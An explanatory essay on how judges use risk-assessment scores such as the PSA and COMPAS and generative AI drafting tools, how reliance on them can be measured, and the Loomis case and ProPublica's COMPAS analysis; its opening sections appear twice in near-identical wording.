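# Judges' Use of AI Decision-Support Tools: What Is Not Disclosed or Audited, and How Reliance Can Be Measured

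## What the tools do, and what it means for a judge to rely on one

A judicial decision-support tool is software that gives a judge a score, a recommendation, a summary, a research answer or a draft, but formally leaves the decision to the judge. Many US courts have long used simple statistical tools to help decide whom to release before trial. More recently, some courts have begun to test generative AI, which is software built on large language models that writes text in response to a request. How much judges rely on either kind of tool is hard to establish, partly because courts publish little about it and partly because people use the word "reliance" for several different quantities.

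### From nine facts to a recommendation

A risk score is a number that software computes from a defendant's recorded characteristics to estimate the chance that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which several US jurisdictions use at the first hearing after an arrest, is a convenient example because its publisher has released the whole formula, which the vendor of COMPAS, a better-known commercial product, has not done. According to the *PSA Research Summary* (2021) from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR), the initiative that publishes the tool, researchers built the PSA on about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions and then validated it on another 500,000. A Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019) explains that they set the weights by logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how strongly each of several facts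 is associated with a yes-or-no outcome, and rounded the results to make scoring easier.

The table shows the points for a hypothetical 30-year-old man arrested for shoplifting. He has another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanor conviction that led to a jail sentence, and one missed court date in the past two years. The points follow Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), and a dash means the factor does not count toward that outcome.

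| Factor | This defendant | Failure to appear | New criminal arrest | New violent criminal arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 30 | – | 0 | – |
| Current violent offense | No | – | – | 0 |
| Pending charge | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed court, past two years | Once | 2 | 1 | – |
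| Missed court, longer ago | No | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | Yes | – | 2 | – |
| **Total points** | | **4** | **7** | **2** |
| **Reported result** | | **4 out of 6** | **5 out of 6** | **No flag** |

The last row comes from a conversion table, which turns three or four points for failure to appear into a score of 4, and seven or eight points for new criminal arrest into a score of 5. It assigns a "violence flag" only at four points or more.

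The PSA alone does not direct a judge to release or detain anybody, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*. The recommendation comes from a grid that local officials write, and the grids differ. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) describes, in simplified form, one used in Dane County, Wisconsin. If both scores are below 5, the grid recommends a signature bond, which means release without a deposit. Otherwise it recommends cash bail. Serious violent charges, extradition or a violence flag led to cash bail automatically. The shoplifter's 5 for new criminal arrest therefore produces a recommendation of cash bail. An undated grid in the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* puts the same pair of scores at Risk Level IV, which means release with intensive supervision,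 including two face-to-face meetings a month.

Without the old jail sentence, the total for new criminal arrest drops from seven points to five, the score drops to 4, and Dane County's recommendation changes to a signature bond. The New Orleans recommendation does not change. So saying that a judge "followed the PSA" has no definite meaning unless the reader knows the local grid. Grids also change. Dane County's framework has since been revised, and APPR's guide leaves both detention and secured money bail out of the matrix.

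APPR also expects judges to depart from the grid sometimes. Its guide gives the example of someone with no criminal history who faces a first-degree violent charge and scores very low. The judge should also weigh the charge, what the lawyers and any victims report, and the person's work, family and housing.

### A clerk made of language models

The company Learned Hand makes generative AI software that drafts orders and research memos for courts. The software uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026). The Los Angeles County Superior Court began a pilot in February 2026. Its executive officer told CalMatters that six judges and their research attorneys were mainly using the tool for research, summarizing motions and helping to draft tentative rulings, the provisional decisions that a judge may prepare before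 a hearing. In Riverside County, seven civil and probate attorneys had access and mainly used it to draft research memos. That court's chief executive said nobody was using it for tentative rulings.

Research attorneys' memos have always shaped what judges read, so in one sense a judge who relies on an AI tool is continuing an old practice. The court takes that view. A spokesperson told CalMatters that the court evaluates the tool against the expectations it has of law clerks and research attorneys.

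### Four questions from outside

A defendant, a reporter or an appeal court might want to know which tool the court has, who used it in this case, what output it produced, and whether that output changed the decision. A judgment or a docket (the court's running list of filings, hearings and orders) normally records none of this. Both record what the judge decided, and a judgment also includes the reasons the judge chose to give.

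Risk scores can be a partial exception. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) obliges local staff to include the results for all nine factors and all three scores on every assessment report. If the report is in a case file that outsiders may read, they can identify the tool and check its arithmetic, but they cannot tell whether the judge considered the report.

When a court uses generative AI, even the tool's name tends to come from outside the case record. Learned Hand (2025) announced its contract with the Michigan Supreme Court in a press release. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026) reported the founder's claim that the company has users in the court systems of ten states. CalMatters learned about the California pilots partly through public records requests. The two pilot courts' policies require disclosure only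 when generative AI has written a document entirely, which would seem to exempt any draft a judge has edited at all. Both courts refused to say whether plaintiffs knew of any testing on their cases.

Public accounts of the Los Angeles pilot are also hard to reconcile. The executive officer spoke of help with tentative rulings. Lawrence Riff, the supervising judge of the civil division, said on a podcast in June that fears that judges are using generative AI to draft orders were misplaced, according to the Daily Journal's *LA Superior Court judges are testing AI. What does that mean?* (2026). Riff's letter that September, *Los Angeles Superior Court* (2026), described the court as evaluating AI as a research tool. A spokesperson added that testing used motions that judges had already decided, although the contract allows tests on live cases. These statements may all be true, since a trial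 draft in a closed case is not an order, but a litigant who can see only the docket cannot check them.

### Agreement is not reliance

*Use* means only that the judge or the judge's staff opened or received the output. *Agreement* is the share of cases in which the decision matches the recommendation, for whatever reason. Some researchers call it adherence, as in *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix*. An *override* is a decision that departs from the recommendation, so the override rate is 100% minus the agreement rate. *Reliance* means that the tool's output caused the judge to decide a case differently than the same judge would have without it.

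A little notation keeps these apart. Let R be the recommendation, D1 the judge's decision with the tool's output in view, and D0 the decision the same judge would make in the same case without it. Writing P for the share of cases, and taking decisions with two options such as release or detain:

- Agreement = P(D1 = R)
- Reliance = P(D1 ≠ D0)
- Net movement toward the tool = P(D1 = R) − P(D0 = R)

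Suppose a judge who never sees the tool releases 80% of defendants, and the tool independently recommends release for 80%. The decision and the recommendation are both for release in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both against it in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They match in 68% of cases even though the judge does not rely on the tool at all, so agreement alone does not show that a judge follows the tool.

Even without reliance, a judge's decisions and a tool's recommendations are probably not independent, because both draw on much of the same criminal record. If each favors release in 80% of cases, agreement without any reliance could range from 60%, if they never pick the same people to hold, to 100%, if they always do. Agreement rates from real cases can be just as weak as evidence of reliance when taken on their own. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues,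 2024) reports counts from a randomized trial in Dane County that work out to 69.9% agreement when the judge did not see the PSA and 75.5% when the judge did.

Net movement corrects for the overlap, but it can also understate reliance. If a judge switches toward the recommendation in 10% of cases and away from it in another 10%, net movement is zero while reliance is 20%. A judge might switch away because a report that recommends release also lists a missed court date the judge had overlooked.

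A judge who often overrides a tool may still be relying on it. If a judge would have disagreed with the tool in 60% of cases without seeing its output, but disagrees in 40% after seeing it, the tool has changed the decision in at least 20% of cases.

### The decision nobody sees

The problem is that D1 and D0 never both occur in one case, because the judge decides only once, either with the score or without it.

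Laboratory researchers measure reliance by asking people to decide, showing them the advice, and letting them revise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found that 20 used some version of this sequence. The share of answers that people change, called the switch fraction, is then a direct estimate of reliance. However, someone who has just committed to an answer may treat advice differently from a judge who sees the score before deciding, and 20 of the 22 experiments used novices.

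The alternative is to show the output in a random subset of cases and withhold it in the rest. Averages over the two groups give P(D1 = R) and P(D0 = R). The difference between them is net movement, but they only set limits on reliance. If agreement in the worked example rose from 68% without the tool to 74% with it, net movement would be 6 points, and reliance could be anywhere from 6% (if every switch is toward the tool) to 58% (if many switches in both directions nearly cancel out). The top of that range is implausible, but ruling it out requires an assumption about how judges behave.

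Some authors define reliance more narrowly. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the probability that a person goes with the AI's recommendation given that it differs from the person's own, or P(D1 = R | D0 ≠ R). Reliance is undefined when the two already match. If judge and tool would differ in 32 cases out of 100 and the judge gives way in 8 of those, with no switches in the other direction, reliance is 25% on this definition, which divides by the 32 disagreements, and 8% on the one above, which divides by all 100 cases. Anyone comparing reliance figures across studies therefore has to check which denominator each study uses.

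### Whether relying was right, and why it happened

*Appropriate reliance* means following the tool when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. Measuring it requires knowing the correct answer as well as D0. In bail hearings, the correct answer is usually unknown for jailed defendants, because nobody can observe what they would have done if released.

Even when the correct answer is known, methods of counting over-reliance differ. Suppose the tool wrongly recommends detention and the judge, who would have detained anyway, detains. The traditional method that Raees and Papangelis describe counts this as over-reliance because the judge accepted bad advice. A newer method excludes the case because the advice changed nothing. I would use the newer method for any claim about a tool's influence, but ordinary court records don't include the judge's decision before seeing the advice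 (D0), so they allow only the traditional count.

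## What the tools do, and what it means for a judge to rely on one

A judicial decision-support tool is software that gives a judge a score, a recommendation, a summary, a research answer or a draft, but formally leaves the decision to the judge. Many US courts have long used simple statistical tools to help decide whom to release before trial. More recently, some courts have begun to test generative AI, which is software built on large language models that writes text on request. How much judges rely on these tools is hard to establish, partly because courts publish little about it and partly because people use the word "reliance" for several different quantities.

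### From nine facts to a recommendation

A risk score is a number that software computes from a defendant's recorded characteristics to estimate the chance that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which several US jurisdictions use at the first hearing after an arrest, is a convenient example because its publisher, the Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR) initiative, discloses the whole formula. The vendor of COMPAS, a better-known commercial product, has not disclosed its formula. According to APPR's *PSA Research Summary* (2021), researchers built the PSA on about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions and then validated it on another 500,000. They set the weights by logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how strongly each of several facts is associated with a yes-or-no outcome, and rounded the results to make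 scoring easier (Stanford Law School fact sheet, 2019).

In this example, police arrest a 30-year-old man for shoplifting. He has another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanor conviction that led to a jail sentence, and one missed court date in the past two years. The points in the table follow Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). A dash means the factor does not count toward that outcome.

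| Factor | This defendant | Failure to appear | New criminal arrest | New violent criminal arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 30 | – | 0 | – |
| Current violent offense | No | – | – | 0 |
| Pending charge | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed court, past two years | Once | 2 | 1 | – |
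| Missed court, longer ago | No | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | Yes | – | 2 | – |
| Total points | | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Reported result | | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No flag |

The last row comes from a conversion table. Three or four points for failure to appear become a score of 4, seven or eight points for new criminal arrest become a score of 5, and only four or more points trigger a "violence flag".

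Local officials write the grid that turns PSA scores into a recommendation, and the grids differ. The PSA alone does not direct a judge to release or detain anybody, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) describes a simplified version of the grid used in Dane County, Wisconsin, which recommended a signature bond (release without a deposit) if both scores were below 5 and cash bail otherwise. Serious violent charges, extradition or a violence flag led to cash bail automatically. The shoplifter, who scored 5 for new criminal arrest, would therefore get a recommendation of cash bail. The City of New Orleans' undated *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* puts the same pair of scores at Risk Level IV, which means release with intensive supervision,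 including two face-to-face meetings a month.

Without the old jail sentence, the total for new criminal arrest would drop from seven points to five, lowering the score to 4. Dane County's recommendation would change to a signature bond, while the New Orleans recommendation would stay the same. Saying that a judge "followed the PSA" therefore has a definite meaning only if the local grid is known, and grids change. Dane County's framework has since changed, and APPR's guide leaves both detention and secured money bail out of the matrix.

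APPR also expects judges to depart from the grid sometimes. Its guide gives the example of someone with no criminal history who scores very low but faces a first-degree violent charge. The judge should also weigh the charge, what the lawyers and any victims report, and the person's work, family and housing.

### A clerk made of language models

Learned Hand is a company whose generative AI software drafts orders and research memos for courts. CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) reports that the software runs on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Los Angeles County Superior Court began a pilot in February 2026. Its executive officer told CalMatters that six judges and their research attorneys were mainly using the tool to research, summarize motions and help draft tentative rulings, the provisional decisions that a judge may prepare before a hearing.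 In Riverside County, seven civil and probate attorneys had access and were mostly using it to draft research memos. That court's chief executive said nobody was using it for tentative rulings.

Research attorneys' memos have always shaped what judges read, so in one sense a judge's reliance on an AI tool is not new. The Los Angeles court takes roughly this view, and a spokesperson told CalMatters that it evaluates the tool against what it expects of law clerks and research attorneys.

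### Four questions from outside

A defendant, a reporter or an appeal court might want to know which tool the court has, who used it in this case, what output it produced, and whether that output changed the decision. Judgments and dockets (a docket is the court's running list of filings, hearings and orders) normally include none of this information. Both record what the judge decided, and a judgment also includes the reasons the judge chose to give.

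Risk scores can be a partial exception. *PSA Requirements* (Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, 2022) requires local staff to include the results for all nine factors and all three scores on every assessment report. If the report is in a case file that outsiders may read, they can identify the tool and check its arithmetic, but they still cannot tell whether the judge considered the report.

When courts use generative AI, even the name of the tool tends to come from a source other than the case record. Learned Hand (2025) announced its contract with the Michigan Supreme Court in a press release. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026) reported the founder's claim that the company has users in the court systems of ten states. CalMatters learned about the California pilots partly through public records requests. The policies of the two courts in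 those pilots require disclosure only when generative AI has written a document entirely, which would seem to exempt a draft that a judge has partly rewritten. Both courts refused to say whether plaintiffs knew of any testing on their cases.

Public accounts of the Los Angeles pilot are also hard to reconcile. The executive officer spoke of help with tentative rulings. Lawrence Riff, the supervising judge of the civil division, said on a podcast in June that fears that judges are using generative AI to draft orders were misplaced, according to the Daily Journal's *LA Superior Court judges are testing AI. What does that mean?* (2026). In a letter that September, *Los Angeles Superior Court*, Riff (2026) described the court as evaluating AI as a research tool. A spokesperson had also said that testing used motions that judges had already decided, although the contract allows tests on live cases.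 These statements may all be true, since a test draft in a closed case is not an order, but a litigant who can see only the docket cannot check them.

### Agreement is not reliance

*Use* means only that the judge or the judge's staff opened or received the output. *Agreement* is the share of cases in which the decision matches the recommendation, for whatever reason. Some researchers call this *adherence*, as in the title of *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix*. An *override* is a decision that departs from the recommendation, so the agreement and override rates add up to 100%. *Reliance* is a causal claim that the same judge would have decided the same case differently without the tool's output.

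A little notation keeps these apart. Let R be the recommendation, D1 the judge's decision with the tool's output in view, and D0 the decision the same judge would make in the same case without it. Writing P for the share of cases, and taking decisions with two options such as release or detain:

- Agreement = P(D1 = R)
- Reliance = P(D1 ≠ D0)
- Net movement toward the tool = P(D1 = R) − P(D0 = R)

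Suppose a judge who never sees the tool's recommendations releases 80% of defendants, and the tool recommends release for 80%, independently of the judge's decisions. The decision and the recommendation are both for release in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both against it in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they match in 68%. A newspaper could accurately report that the judge agrees with the tool about two times in three, even though the judge does not rely on it at all.

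The assumption of independence is artificial, because judges and risk scores both draw on much of the same criminal record. With those 80% release rates, agreement without any reliance could be anywhere from 60%, if the judge and the tool never mark the same people for detention, to 100%, if they always do. Real agreement rates can be just as uninformative on their own. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports counts from a randomized trial in Dane County that work out to 69.9% agreement when the judge did not see the PSA and 75.5% when the judge did.

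Net movement corrects for the overlap, but it can also understate reliance. If a judge switches toward the recommendation in 10% of cases and away from it in another 10%, net movement is zero but reliance is 20%. A judge might switch away because a report that recommends release also lists a missed court date that the judge had overlooked.

Frequent overrides, by contrast, can make a judge seem less reliant on the tool than they are. Suppose a judge would have disagreed with the tool in 60% of cases without seeing its output, but disagrees in 40% after seeing it. The judge still overrides the tool often, but it has changed the decision in at least 20% of cases.

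### The decision nobody sees

Only one of D1 and D0 occurs in any case, because the judge decides once, either with the score or without it. The other decision stays hypothetical.

Laboratory researchers measure reliance by asking people to decide, showing them the advice, and letting them revise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used a version of this sequence. The share of answers that people change, called the switch fraction, is a direct estimate of reliance. But someone who has just committed to an answer may treat advice differently from a judge who sees the score before deciding, and 20 of the 22 experiments recruited novices.

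The alternative is to show the output in a random subset of cases and withhold it in the rest. Averages over the two groups give P(D1 = R) and P(D0 = R), and the difference between them is net movement. They only set limits on reliance. If agreement in the worked example rose from 68% without the tool to 74% with it, net movement would be 6 points, but reliance could be anywhere from 6% (if every switch is toward the tool) to 58% (if many switches in both directions nearly cancel out). The top of that range is hard to believe, but ruling it out requires an assumption about how judges behave.

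*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance more narrowly, as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own decision, or P(D1 = R | D0 ≠ R). It leaves reliance undefined when the two agree. Suppose a judge and a tool would differ in 32 of 100 cases, and the judge switches to the tool's recommendation in 8 of those and never switches away from it in the rest. Reliance is then 25% on this definition (8 of 32) and 8% on the one above (8 of 100), so results from different studies are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

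### Whether relying was right, and why it happened

*Appropriate reliance* means following the tool when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. Measuring it requires knowing the correct answer, which is usually incomplete for bail decisions because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

Even when the correct decision is known, methods of counting over-reliance differ. Suppose the tool wrongly recommends detention and the judge, who would have detained anyway, detains. The traditional count that Raees and Papangelis describe treats this as over-reliance because the judge accepted bad advice. A newer approach leaves the case out because the advice did not change the decision. The newer approach is better for claims about a tool's influence, but it requires D0, which ordinary court records do not contain. Guo and colleagues add that two judges can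 rely on a tool equally and still make decisions of different quality. Both may defer to the tool in the same share of disagreements, but one does so when the tool is the better guide and the other more or less at random.

Reliance also does not show that the tool persuaded the judge. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a judge for whom a mistake is worse when it goes against the recommendation, for instance because a release that ends badly will bring criticism. If a wrongful release weighs three times as much as a wrongful jailing, the judge should jail only when the risk is above 1/(1 + 3) = 25%. If defying a recommendation to jail adds one more unit to the weight of a wrongful release, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 3 + 1) = 20%. A judge who puts a defendant's risk at 22%, after considering everything including the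 recommendation, would then jail the defendant, but would release them without the added penalty. The model is theoretical and the numbers are invented, but the motive is easy to recognize.

That judge may have read every page of the file, whereas *automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other available information. Evidence of automation bias has to show a failure to check, for example cases in which a judge accepted a wrong score although the file contradicted it. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on risk scores in criminal courts and found at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, frequent overrides, and no sign of over-reliance. They also say that the research is young and includes few good studies. Their review left out tools that generate documents, so its findings do not extend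 to machine-written memos.

### Why a memo is harder to measure than a score

Suppose a motion makes three arguments and the generated summary mentions only two. The judge reads the summary, turns to the motion with those two in mind, and denies it. The tool made no recommendation, so there is no agreement or override to count, and those are two of the easiest things to count. The judge may still have relied on the tool, since they might have granted the motion if they had read it without the summary, but nothing in the file would show this. The tool may also change the reasons in an opinion without changing the result, and a comparison of outcomes would miss that.

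A draft ruling proposes an outcome, a structure and a set of authorities. One Los Angeles judge, speaking on condition of anonymity, told CalMatters they feared that courts would take such a draft as a reference point and "get stuck to that initial analysis". The county's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, told KFI AM 640 that he had a similar worry, that tentative rulings written by AI could subtly sway a judge's thinking. These are worries rather than findings. Learned Hand responds that its software checks every sentence of a generated order against the sources it cites, so that judges can verify it themselves. That should help with false statements, but it would not reveal an argument that the draft leaves out, because the software checks only the sentences in the draft.

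Generated legal text also has a weaker benchmark than a PSA score. The score can be checked against whether a released defendant comes to court, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the legal correctness of an opinion is intrinsically difficult to measure. Anyone with the nine facts can recompute a PSA score years later, but a generated memo depends on the request, the documents and the version of the model, so it is probably lost unless the court keeps a copy.

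Courts' tests of these tools mostly don't measure reliance. In Michigan, pilot users compared Learned Hand's output with the court's own work from past cases, and Los Angeles says it runs the tool on motions that judges have already decided. Such a test can show how often the software reaches the same result as the judge did unaided, which is P(D0 = R) for drafts that propose an outcome. To learn how the software affects judges, a court would have to let them decide some motions with the memo and comparable ones without it.

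## A score the defendant could not inspect: COMPAS and State v. Loomis

A Wisconsin judge sent Eric Loomis to prison after reading his COMPAS scores. Unlike a defendant with a PSA score, Loomis could not recompute his scores, because the company that developed COMPAS treats the formula as a trade secret. He appealed, and Wisconsin's highest court had to decide whether a judge may use a score that nobody in the courtroom can check.

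### The sentence

Prosecutors in La Crosse County believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), they charged him as a repeat offender with five counts, including recklessly endangering safety and two firearm offenses. Loomis denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three counts on terms that still let the judge consider them. The two convictions carried a combined maximum of 17 and a half years. Judge Scott Horne imposed consecutive sentences of four and seven years, for a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

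Before sentencing, the judge ordered a presentence investigation report, which gives background on the defendant. It came with a COMPAS assessment, which draws on the criminal file and an interview. A bar chart showed pretrial risk, risk of reoffending and risk of violent reoffending, each on a scale from one to ten, and Loomis scored high on all three. The assessment also listed 21 questions with their answers, which recorded 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. The presentence report warned against using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how harsh a sentence to impose.

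The prosecutor still cited the scores as factors in sentencing. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record on supervision and the risk assessment tools.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that a judge looking at the chart could not know whether the software was comparing the defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge denied the request, explaining that he had used COMPAS to corroborate his own findings and that without it the sentence "would have been exactly the same". In the previous section's notation, he was claiming that D1 equaled D0.

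### What the court allowed and what it barred

Loomis argued that the score denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, because he could not check its accuracy, it was based on group statistics, and it took his gender into account.

On accuracy, the court began with earlier cases that entitle defendants to see and respond to the information a judge uses. Loomis had the same report as the judge, so he could verify the 21 answers and argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong. The court accepted that he could not review how COMPAS turned answers into scores, but held that this did not violate his rights.

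That missing step matters when someone finds a mistake. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes a prisoner, Glenn Rodríguez, who noticed an error on his COMPAS form only after a parole board had denied him parole. He could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the error had affected his score.

The court agreed that a sentence determined by COMPAS might violate the right to an individualized sentence, because the software can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk person. It found no violation when a judge weighs the score with other factors. The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. The state said it compared men with men and women with women, while Loomis said it treated gender as a risk factor. The court held that using gender made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis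 had not proved that the judge relied on gender in sentencing him.

The justices then set rules for later cases. A judge may consult the scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and to set the conditions of that supervision. The judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, or as the determinative factor in deciding on community supervision. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

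One permitted use, assessing whether a defendant can live safely in the community, is very close to a barred one, deciding whether to send the defendant to prison. A judge who rules out probation on safety grounds has in most cases also decided on prison. Loomis's judge cited the risk tools when ruling out probation.

The court also required every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment to list these limits and give five warnings:

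- The vendor has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and computes scores.
- The scores use group data, so they identify high-risk groups and not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
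- The developer intended COMPAS for corrections decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The warnings may make a judge more careful, but they give a defendant no new way to check a score. The justices could not check one either. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. The court had also refused, over her dissent, to let the developer, Northpointe, file a brief. She would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record.

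### Could anyone check that the score made no difference?

The court upheld the sentence because it found that the score had not been determinative and that the judge had given it "little or no weight". It had the presentence report, the transcripts, and the judge's later explanation as evidence. None of these shows what sentence he would have chosen without the COMPAS pages.

The transcript could read the same whether or not the score affected the sentence. Either way, it could list a serious crime, a long record, failures on supervision and a high risk score. Suppose the judge had been leaning toward three years in prison, and the three high bars persuaded him to make it six. With a maximum of 17 and a half years, the crime, the record and the supervision failures could justify either sentence, so a judge can easily name independent reasons even when the score did affect the outcome.

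Loomis's lawyer conceded at oral argument that he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. The concession suggests that the other factors were legally sufficient, but it doesn't establish whether this judge would have imposed the same sentence based on them alone.

The judge's account is evidence, and he may well have been right, since much of what went into the scores was in the criminal record he had already read. But he gave it afterward, while defending his ruling, and he had never had to choose a sentence without the scores. He could have made the claim easier to check by writing down a provisional sentence before he read the COMPAS pages.

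Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. She used a dictionary definition of "rely," which is to be dependent on something or to place full confidence in it. Reliance in the causal sense requires only that the score change the sentence. A judge who treats the score as one factor among ten, and adds a year because of it, has relied on it in that sense but has only considered it in hers. An appeals court could probably enforce her distinction only against a judge who openly deferred to the software.

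### Testing the predictions without the formula

Seven weeks before the ruling, ProPublica published a test of COMPAS that did not require access to its formula. Its reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters matched these people to criminal records by name and date of birth, and for most of the analysis counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

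COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica combined medium and high as "higher risk". Its counts give the following rates:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those rearrested | 28% | 48% |
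| Rearrested, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasized that, among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher-risk. Northpointe rejected each claim of racial bias and, as Rudin and colleagues note, used a different definition of fairness. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, also disputed the finding and attributed it to faulty statistics. ProPublica's own numbers partly support the critics, because Black and white defendants labeled higher-risk were rearrested at roughly similar rates.

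Simple arithmetic explains how both sides could cite accurate figures. Let p be the share of a group that is rearrested, V the share rearrested among those rated higher risk, and T the share of rearrested people whom the tool had rated higher risk. Then:

False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × T

For Black defendants, p is 0.514, V is 0.630 and T is 0.720, which gives a false alarm rate of 45%. Lowering p to the white defendants' 0.394, with V and T unchanged, gives 27%. So even if the label meant the same thing for both groups and caught the same share of reoffenders, it would still produce a higher false alarm rate in the group with more rearrests. Whether that is unfair depends on which kind of equality matters more. The value of p is based on arrests, which depend on policing as well as crime.

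*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had also mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its two-year samples. This inflates both p and V but does not affect the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people who were not rearrested.

COMPAS's predictive accuracy looked ordinary. When only one of two defendants reoffended, its risk categories ranked the pair correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review that found values between 0.64 and 0.73 on a similar measure for six pretrial tools.

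### Attempts to rebuild the formula

Northpointe gave ProPublica the basics of its formula, which includes education and employment, but kept the calculations secret. Researchers had to try to infer them from the scores.

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, compared COMPAS with untrained people. They gave each of 400 online participants short descriptions of 50 real defendants and asked who would commit another crime within two years. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, report that the participants were 62% accurate and COMPAS was 65% accurate. They got nearly identical results when they repeated the experiment under similar conditions, but algorithms beat people in three other datasets.

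Dressel and Farid also found that predictions based on two facts, a defendant's age and number of prior convictions, could be as accurate as those of COMPAS, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Northpointe, by then doing business as equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the researchers had wrongly described the risk model as using 137 inputs. It said most of these were needs factors that the model did not use for prediction. It also objected that the researchers had no independent validation sample.

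A two-fact model that matches COMPAS's accuracy may still classify individual defendants differently. If each is right about 65 of 100 defendants, their errors may fall on different people, and the two could disagree about as many as 70. The simpler model's accuracy is a good reason to ask whether courts need the commercial product, but the model can't be used to explain why COMPAS rated Loomis high risk.

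Rudin and colleagues tried to recover part of the COMPAS formula. According to Northpointe's documentation, the raw score is a weighted sum that rises with subscales such as criminal involvement and falls linearly with the defendant's current age and age at first arrest. The researchers had data on all four items for criminal involvement, but on none of the 12 for work and education or the 10 for substance abuse.

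The researchers worked around the missing data by examining the lowest scores at each age. Someone with no record before the current arrest should have a score that reflects little except age. If the documentation is accurate, the lowest scores should fall in a straight line as age rises, but the decline slows at older ages. In the general score, each additional year takes off about 0.056 points up to age 33, 0.032 from there to 50, and 0.021 after that. The method assumes that at most ages the data include somebody with the lowest possible value on every subscale. The researchers could check this only for the items they had.

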